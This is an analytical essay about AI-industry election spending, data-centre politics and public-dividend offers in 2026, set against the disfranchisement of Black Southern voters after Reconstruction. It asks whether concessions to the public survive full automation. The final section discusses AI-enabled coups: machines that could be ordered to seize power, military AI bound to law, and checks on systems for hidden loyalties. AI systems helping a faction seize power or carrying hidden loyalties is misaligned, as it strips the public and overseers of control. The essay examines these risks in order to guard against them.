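Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the network's funds at $125 million. The rival network, Public First, wanted stricter oversight. Its committee Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

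NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, gives the results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

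The success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most visible success was in June, when Bores lost his primary even though his side had spent almost twice as much.

The committees mostly used television ads, text messages and mail. Some of the ads did not mention AI. One for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and praised investment in American technology. A faction that advertises this way can help elect lawmakers without persuading voters of its position on AI. AI chatbots have beaten professional canvassers in experiments and could make later campaigns cheaper and more effective.

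Both networks largely withdrew once the primaries were over. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, relayed in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept and Leading the Future explain this differently, and both may be right. The Intercept says the industry saw how unpopular it had become. Leading the Future says money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

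The industry did badly where it spent late and openly. The $4.8 million in the UA.News article's title went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

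Some politicians took the industry's help and then sided with voters. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These cases support the elite-rivalry reply, since the candidates valued votes over a donor's goodwill.

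However, the industry does not need to win over the public to keep federal law as it is. A new law has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

### Rival offers on data centers

Texas was the clearest case of outbidding. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still granting some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and won the election.

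Abbott's pause was a real concession, because he used the powers of his office before anyone had voted. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, two other centers of construction, after campaigning against data centers. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after attacking his opponent for voting to give data center developers tax breaks.

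It is less clear that opposition to data centers won these races. Talking Points Memo's article, by the researchers who ran the August survey, reports that opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democrats for Congress, after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That is a correlation in voting intentions, and Trump was unpopular for many other reasons. Reason cites an analysis showing that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to most Republican candidates having also turned against data centers, so that the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted Republican. A party has little reason to compete for voters who will support it anyway.

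Town and county voters also decided 41 measures directly, most of which would ban, pause or restrict data centers. Opponents of data centers won 39 of them by Reason's count and 40 by Talking Points Memo's. Measures in Ohio banned construction, and one in Maine halted it for 180 days.

The votes suggest that control over local planning is another asset people might keep after full automation. Data centers need land and electricity, and a community with this control can refuse to host them. Machines cannot grant permits, and a faction would gain from getting a permit when its rivals are short of sites. Like votes and shares, though, this asset depends on rules. A national government could overrule the towns, or a company could build abroad. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that built abroad.

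### Offers of money

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand half of their shares to a public fund. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a first annual dividend of 5%, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). It would also pay for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The government would receive votes and board seats, so the public would gain some control over the companies. Congress's research service warned that companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

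Trump took up a similar idea the same month. He planned to meet AI executives about giving something back, and promised that "the public will become very rich", according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). No legal mechanism existed for the idea, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

In late September, a month after calling opponents of data centers "backwards and poor", Trump promised that people living near the centers would benefit directly, and said that "you could call it a dividend because a dividend sounds right". He gave no amount, according to The New Republic's *Trump Promises to Hand Out More Cash* (2026). In October he urged the companies to pay local residents a share of their profits, according to an Iranian state broadcaster's summary of a Reuters report. His promise was not yet much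 of a concession, because he still had not settled who would pay or how much.

On October 18 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. Within hours Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, replied that Anthropic should give the shares "directly to the public". He promised to give one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America in 2027.

Sophia and Sultan's *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* values Anthropic's offer at $75–100 billion and Musk's at roughly $11 billion. Even $100 billion, divided equally among 340 million Americans, would be a one-time payment of about $290 each. Musk's pledge amounts to about 1% of the 6.42 billion shares he held in June and would give each child less than $150.

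Neither offer gives the public anything it can claim. Anthropic's fund needs stockholders' approval, the company will own it, and nobody has said how it will be run. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that the company did not answer when Fox Business asked whether Americans would receive the shares directly. Musk gave no details, and The Straits Times' *Musk says he will gift SpaceX shares to ‘every kid in America’* (2026) mentions his history of announcing plans that come to nothing. Anthropic was also preparing its initial public offering, so its audience included investors as well as the general public.

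Several Democrats proposed rights that people could enforce in court. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes three bills:

- Senator Ron Wyden's would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%.
- Senator Mark Kelly's would put a 50% tax on the AI industry's excess profits and could use the money to retrain displaced workers.
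- A House bill would tax AI companies by how much text their systems process, at a rate that rises with unemployment.

Representative Pramila Jayapal went further on control, proposing that AI companies be required to get a federal charter and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. In late November the plan was still a framework and not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

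| Offer | Money committed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's public fund | None unless it passes | Bill |
| Trump's dividend | No amount given | None |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its shares, if stockholders agree | None the public could use |
| Musk's shares for children | About $11 billion, promised in a post | None |
| Bills on benefits and AI taxes | None unless they pass | Bills |
| Jayapal's charters | None | Framework |
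| Texas's pause on permits | None | Decision by the governor |
| Local limits on data centers | None | Approved by voters |

Only the last two had official force, and both dealt with where companies could build. No one had yet received money from any of the offers.

### Where the rivals agreed

The rivals also made agreements among themselves. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Critics called it "as dangerous as it is absurd", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. An election was five weeks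 away, and Anthropic was funding one side while OpenAI's president funded the other.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for wider cooperation in a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord.

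An agreement between rivals need not hurt the public. A joint slowdown might be worth more to people than a $290 payment, and most respondents in Gallup's poll accepted slower progress in exchange for safety. But the public has no part in the agreement and no way to hold the companies to it.

Although the two committees competed, both of their networks promoted AI and drew most of their money from the technology industry. People who wanted to stop construction, or to ban the most powerful systems, had to look elsewhere. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar appealed to them in September with a bill to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years and remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The AI companies' agreement did not prevent such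 proposals, because politicians did not need the companies' permission to run.

### Voters shut out of a boom

Andy Hall, a political economist who writes the newsletter Free Systems, argued in May 2026 that the real backlash against AI had not begun. AI companies forecast a future in which the economy grows quickly while jobs disappear, which Hall calls jobless prosperity. The rich lose money too in a recession, but in this future voters would see other people getting rich and be "furious about being shut out". He thinks voters might stop the boom.

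Hall expected this to happen if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. By recent estimates, each extra point of unemployment takes about one point off the vote share of the president's party, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. The anger could spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbors. Hall admits that his threshold is arbitrary, and the estimates come from periods when unemployment and growth moved in opposite directions.

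The backlash seems to have started sooner than Hall predicted. He defined it as concrete demands for punitive policies, and in May he found few. By November Sanders had his bill, and dozens of communities had voted to restrict data centers. Voters were already angry about electricity prices, though they had little reason yet to be angry about jobs, since Congress's research service had found no evidence by July that AI was widely disrupting the labor market. Hall may still be right about the scale, because an issue that 3% of voters put first could become much larger if many people lost their jobs.

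Hall also doubts that AI companies can settle the matter in advance. OpenAI has proposed a shorter working week, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic has suggested taxes on computing power and aid for workers whose jobs are automated. Hall expects the public to treat these proposals as a first offer in a negotiation that has not begun, because lasting settlements in the past resulted from conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, for example, responded to pressure from the populist senator Huey Long and from workers who occupied their factories.

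Voters shut out of a boom could punish a party without withholding any work, so elite rivalry could still give them leverage after full automation. But strikes were part of the pressure in Hall's example, and Britain's postwar welfare state, which he also cites, followed mass mobilization for war and depended on organized labor.

Money might not be enough to satisfy such voters. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. The offer was hypothetical, and Google DeepMind supported the survey. If the answers are a fair guide, a faction that offered only dividends could lose some voters to a rival that promised them a role.

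### A public that still had something to withhold

The competitors of 2026 were courting people who still worked, paid taxes and voted, and they spent heavily on the election because the votes would decide who governed.

After the Bores race, OpenAI president Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from the company's employees. OpenAI needed those employees, and they had more influence over Brockman than most voters did, but an AI company that ran without staff would have no employees to pressure it.

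Abbott, too, had reasons to listen that a later governor might lack. Texans could vote him out, and their taxes and labor supported the state he ran. His reversal doesn't show what he would have done if the companies seeking the permits had also supplied his revenue and police.

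## Whether concessions last after one faction wins

In 2026, Texans who opposed data centers helped elect a governor who had promised to halt construction. Their main hold over her is the next election. A faction makes concessions while a contest is undecided, but it chooses whether to keep them after it has won. This is the commitment problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why the rich gave poor people the vote.

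Suppose a winning faction has promised the public 10 a year and values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. Keeping the promise forever costs it 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so it will pay only if the public could do at least 100 of damage in response to a broken promise. If automation cuts that damage to 20, the faction will pay no more than 2 a year, however strong the public was when it won the promise. Similarly, Mao disbanded the Red Guards in 1968, once he no longer needed them.

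Acemoglu and Robinson treat the vote as the way to make concessions last, but the winning faction may be able to take it away. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later argued that Southern elites used other kinds of power to keep control despite formal elections.

### Black voters in the American South

After the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, the Union army enforced Black men's right to vote in the defeated South, where the Republican Party relied on their support. In 1876, about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina. Naidu says that these gains lasted only as long as the army was willing to enforce them. The army withdrew during the 1870s, and the Democrats, the party of the white elite, regained power through violence and fraud.

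Black voting continued for another two decades, partly because rival politicians wanted the votes. Democrats also competed for Black votes and sometimes bought them, according to Macmillan's US history textbook. In the early 1890s, farmers ruined by low cotton prices founded the Populist Party, which threatened to split the white vote. The Georgia Populist leader Thomas Watson promised a secret ballot and a program that would help both races (*The Negro Question in the South*, 1892). His party invited two Black delegates to its state convention and demanded an end to convict leasing, under which Georgia rented prisoners, most of them Black, to mining companies.

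According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Populist Party*, the Populists "desperately needed the Black vote and made concessions to gain it". But they never won Georgia, and in Watson's district they used the Ku Klux Klan to intimidate Black people who wanted to vote Democratic. Most Black supporters eventually decided that the party was opportunistic and went back to the Republicans.

Black voters in North Carolina gained more. Populists and Republicans there disagreed about money, banks and railroads, but both believed the Democrats rigged elections. According to the online encyclopedia NCpedia, they joined forces in 1894 and won the legislature. In 1895 they made voting easier, especially for Black men, and raised taxes for schools. About 1,000 Black officials served under the alliance, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Fusion Politics*.

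These concessions lasted four years. The Democrats used the presence of Black officeholders to rouse white voters, and by 1898 only fear of the Democrats held the alliance together. The Democrats won that year's election through a white supremacy campaign and violence, and repealed the new election laws in 1899. A constitutional amendment restricting the vote passed in 1900, and by 1902 Black turnout was close to zero.

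In Louisiana, Populists and Republicans jointly backed John Pharr, one of the state's richest sugar planters, for governor in 1896. 64 Parishes' *Populism* describes massive violence on election day. Officials reported a narrow Democratic victory, with no Populist votes in many of the mostly Black parishes (counties). The Democratic legislature then passed new election laws, and voter registration collapsed.

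| Year | Registered white voters | Registered Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 164,088 | 130,344 |
| 1898 | 74,133 | 12,902 |
| 1900 | 125,437 | 5,320 |
| 1904 | – | 1,342 |
| 1922 | – | 598 |

The figure for 1904 comes from school revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Excluding Black Voters (Edexcel A-Level History)*, which also put Black registration in 1896 at about 130,000. The Equal Justice Initiative gives the 1904 total as 1,000. The other figures come from 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*.

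Black registration had therefore fallen by 90% before the Democrats held a referendum on calling a convention to write a new Louisiana constitution. The constitution of 1898 imposed a poll tax of a dollar a year. It also required voters either to own property worth $300 or to pass a literacy test, which Democratic registrars could grade as they liked. A "grandfather clause" exempted men whose father or grandfather had been a registered voter in 1867, when former slaves could not vote in Louisiana. The convention also based seats in the legislature on total population, so white voters in mostly Black parishes gained influence from neighbors who could no longer vote.

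Black citizens sued repeatedly, but state courts and the US Supreme Court ruled against them. The Court did strike down the grandfather clause in 1915, but long after it had served its purpose.

Many former Populists decided that Black men were unreliable allies and wanted them off the voter rolls. Watson demanded that Black voters be disfranchised when he supported Hoke Smith for governor of Georgia in 1906. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia, Smith kept his promise to Watson, whose white followers could still vote. Smith also abolished convict leasing, so Black Georgians received one of the things the Populists had offered them at about the time they lost the vote.

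### Why being needed as workers was not enough

Southern landowners depended on Black labor throughout this period. Naidu measured the effects of disfranchisement by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8–22%. Teachers per child fell by 10–23% in Black schools, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland values rose 3.5%, although 4% of the Black population left.

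From these results, Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%. These estimates depend on the assumptions of his model, so they are less certain than the comparisons between counties.

Black workers could move away, and many later left the South. But they left one family at a time, which didn't win back the vote. Labor gives people leverage only if they can withhold it together, and the South's labor and tenancy laws favored landowners. Under full automation, workers couldn't even leave for a place where employers wanted their labor.

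Some scholars, including the political scientist V. O. Key, thought that violence and fraud had already ended Black political influence and that the new laws merely confirmed the loss. Naidu's results and Louisiana's registration figures suggest that the laws had an effect of their own, though registered voters were not always free to vote as they wished.

Until the 1890s the federal government had also prosecuted election fraud and violence in the South. In 1890 Congress rejected a bill to strengthen federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 the Democrats repealed the existing enforcement laws. Republicans, occupied with the northern economy and foreign policy, let the repeal happen, and Black voters lost the one outside faction that had been willing to defend them.

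### Transfers that nobody can recall

Caesar could cut Rome's grain list by more than half because a ration is easy to stop. Education is much harder to take back. Republican officials in the Reconstruction South saw schools partly as a substitute for land reform, which was politically impossible. Later governments could deprive Black schools of teachers, but adults who had already learned to read kept that skill.

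Reading and other skills are the hardest transfers to take back, and automated force would not change this. But after full automation these skills would no longer earn a wage, so they would do little to support people.

### Citizens who defend a shared limit

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Barry Weingast, 1997) explains how citizens can hold a ruler to a limit. In its model, two groups can remove the ruler only if both resist, so the ruler tries to cheat one group and share the proceeds with the other. The limit holds if each group resists when the ruler cheats the other. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts call for resistance.

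Suppose each group has 10 a year and resisting costs each of them 1. The ruler takes 4 from group B and gives 1 of it to group A. If A resists alongside B, it has 9 this year and 10 in later years. If A stays quiet, it has 11 this year, but B will not help when the ruler takes 4 from A, which leaves A with 6 in later years. A should resist if it values next year's money at more than a third of this year's. But if A is sure that the ruler will only ever take from B, it can keep 11 every year and has no reason to resist.

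Southern Democrats used race to assure many white voters that they would not be disfranchised next. The grandfather clause served the same purpose, although the poll tax still kept many poor white men from voting. Gray and Jenkins (2024) argue that voters also helped bring about disfranchisement, which is usually blamed on Democratic politicians. The evidence is mixed, because Louisiana's legislators put their constitution into effect without a vote, fearing that even a much smaller electorate would reject it. Kuwaitis also offered little open resistance when the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

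Weingast's mechanism works only if joint resistance can stop the ruler. A ruler with an automated army could take from both groups, however well they coordinated. Citizens could still use the mechanism at elections if the factions accepted the vote count. Factions with their own armed machines could also use it to protect each other from a would-be dictator, but they would not need to include the public.

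### Courts and elections as insurance

A ruling party may protect its opponents' rights because it expects to be in opposition one day. J. Mark Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994) uses this idea to compare the United States, where parties alternate in power and mostly leave federal judges alone, with Japan, where one party governed for decades and could influence judges' careers. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies it to the design of constitutional courts and finds that South Korea, where several parties of similar strength negotiated the constitution, created a stronger court than Taiwan, where one party dominated.

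Suppose independent courts reduce a party's benefits by 10 units in each term it governs and protect 30 units in each term it is out of power. The party gains from keeping them only if its chance of governing in any term is below 75%. A party that expects to win nearly every election does better without them. Louisiana's Democrats were in that position after 1898 because they had disenfranchised the voters who might have defeated them.

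This mechanism could work after full automation if every faction thought it might lose and expected the winner's machines to obey a court. But factions might seek protection only for themselves. Courts that protected shareholders and former officeholders would meet most of the factions' needs without guaranteeing anyone else an income or a vote.

As long as factions stayed balanced, each would still fear losing and need allies. This balance would protect the public only while at least one strong faction gained from defending it. Black Southerners lost such protection when the Republicans lost interest in defending them. Automated force makes the balance harder to judge, because a faction could gain a decisive lead in software that its rivals cannot see. Once one faction has won outright, it has no rivals to restrain it and no need to keep concessions as insurance against losing power.

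### What democracy denies to elites

Bagg argues in *The Power of the Multitude* that democracy is valuable mainly because it denies power to elites. Responding to critics who want to give better-informed people more say, he largely accepts their evidence that voters are ignorant. But he thinks elections are still worth having because they make it harder for rulers to entrench themselves and use the state for their own ends.

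Bagg thinks three things restrain elected leaders from entrenching themselves. They may lose the next election and face retaliation, organized opponents can resist them, and some people are sincerely committed to the rules. He considers this commitment too weak to rely on alone, and political polarization weakens it further.

Bagg also opposes making voters pass a competence test, because incumbents would design it. A party with a small, temporary majority could exclude its opponents' supporters and make its majority last. Louisiana's Understanding Clause, which gave local officials wide discretion over who could register, is evidence for his fear. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White 2021) found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used the clause, with little effect on white registration.

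Cheap AI persuasion would weaken Bagg's argument less than it would weaken the hope that factions will outbid each other, because the argument does not depend on voters choosing wisely or winning anything. A public that received no concessions could still benefit from being able to remove its rulers. But organized opposition restrains leaders partly because it can take up arms as a last resort. After full automation, only opponents who controlled armed machines could make that threat.

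Bagg thinks governments must sometimes use their power to redistribute private wealth, because limits on government can allow that wealth to grow until its owners capture the state. This is a reason for governments to spread ownership and control of AI while voters can still influence them.

### Spreading control before full automation

Drago and Laine propose three steps for escaping the intelligence curse. The first is to protect society against AI catastrophes, which would also weaken the security argument for concentrating control. The second is to put AI in ordinary people's hands, and the third is to make institutions more democratic. If the second step succeeded, a few people would not control all the machines, so full automation as this report assumes it would never arrive.

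**Wide ownership of AI capital.** Under Sanders's proposed public fund, whoever controlled the government would also control the public's shares. Shares held by millions of individuals would be harder to take quietly, though their owners would struggle to act together. Both kinds of ownership depend on law. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, even though Alaskans could still vote and work. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the state's supreme court held that the dividend needed legislative approval each year.

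**Personal AI systems.** Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive in the short term, and later to align systems directly with individual users. A system that served its user could expose a faction's lies and help people organize. It would also give people some productive capacity of their own, which they could withhold if others needed it. But a company can alter or switch off a system that runs in its data center. A system on the user's own hardware is safer, but it would still need electricity and replacement parts, and factions would have far more computing power.

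**Military AI bound to law.** Machines that refused unlawful orders would replace one protection that human soldiers provided. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in their paper on AI-enabled coups, want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The proposal is weaker against a faction that changes the law first. Louisiana's courts upheld the rules that disenfranchised Black voters, so machines that obeyed the law would have enforced those rules.

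The safeguard would have to cover changes to voting rights and to the machines' instructions, for example by requiring opposition parties to consent to them. Inspectors from rival factions would also need to check the systems for hidden loyalties. This is the most important of the three proposals, because shares and personal AI systems are worth little if the winner can send drones to take them. Rival factions would probably have to agree to it before any of them pulled ahead.
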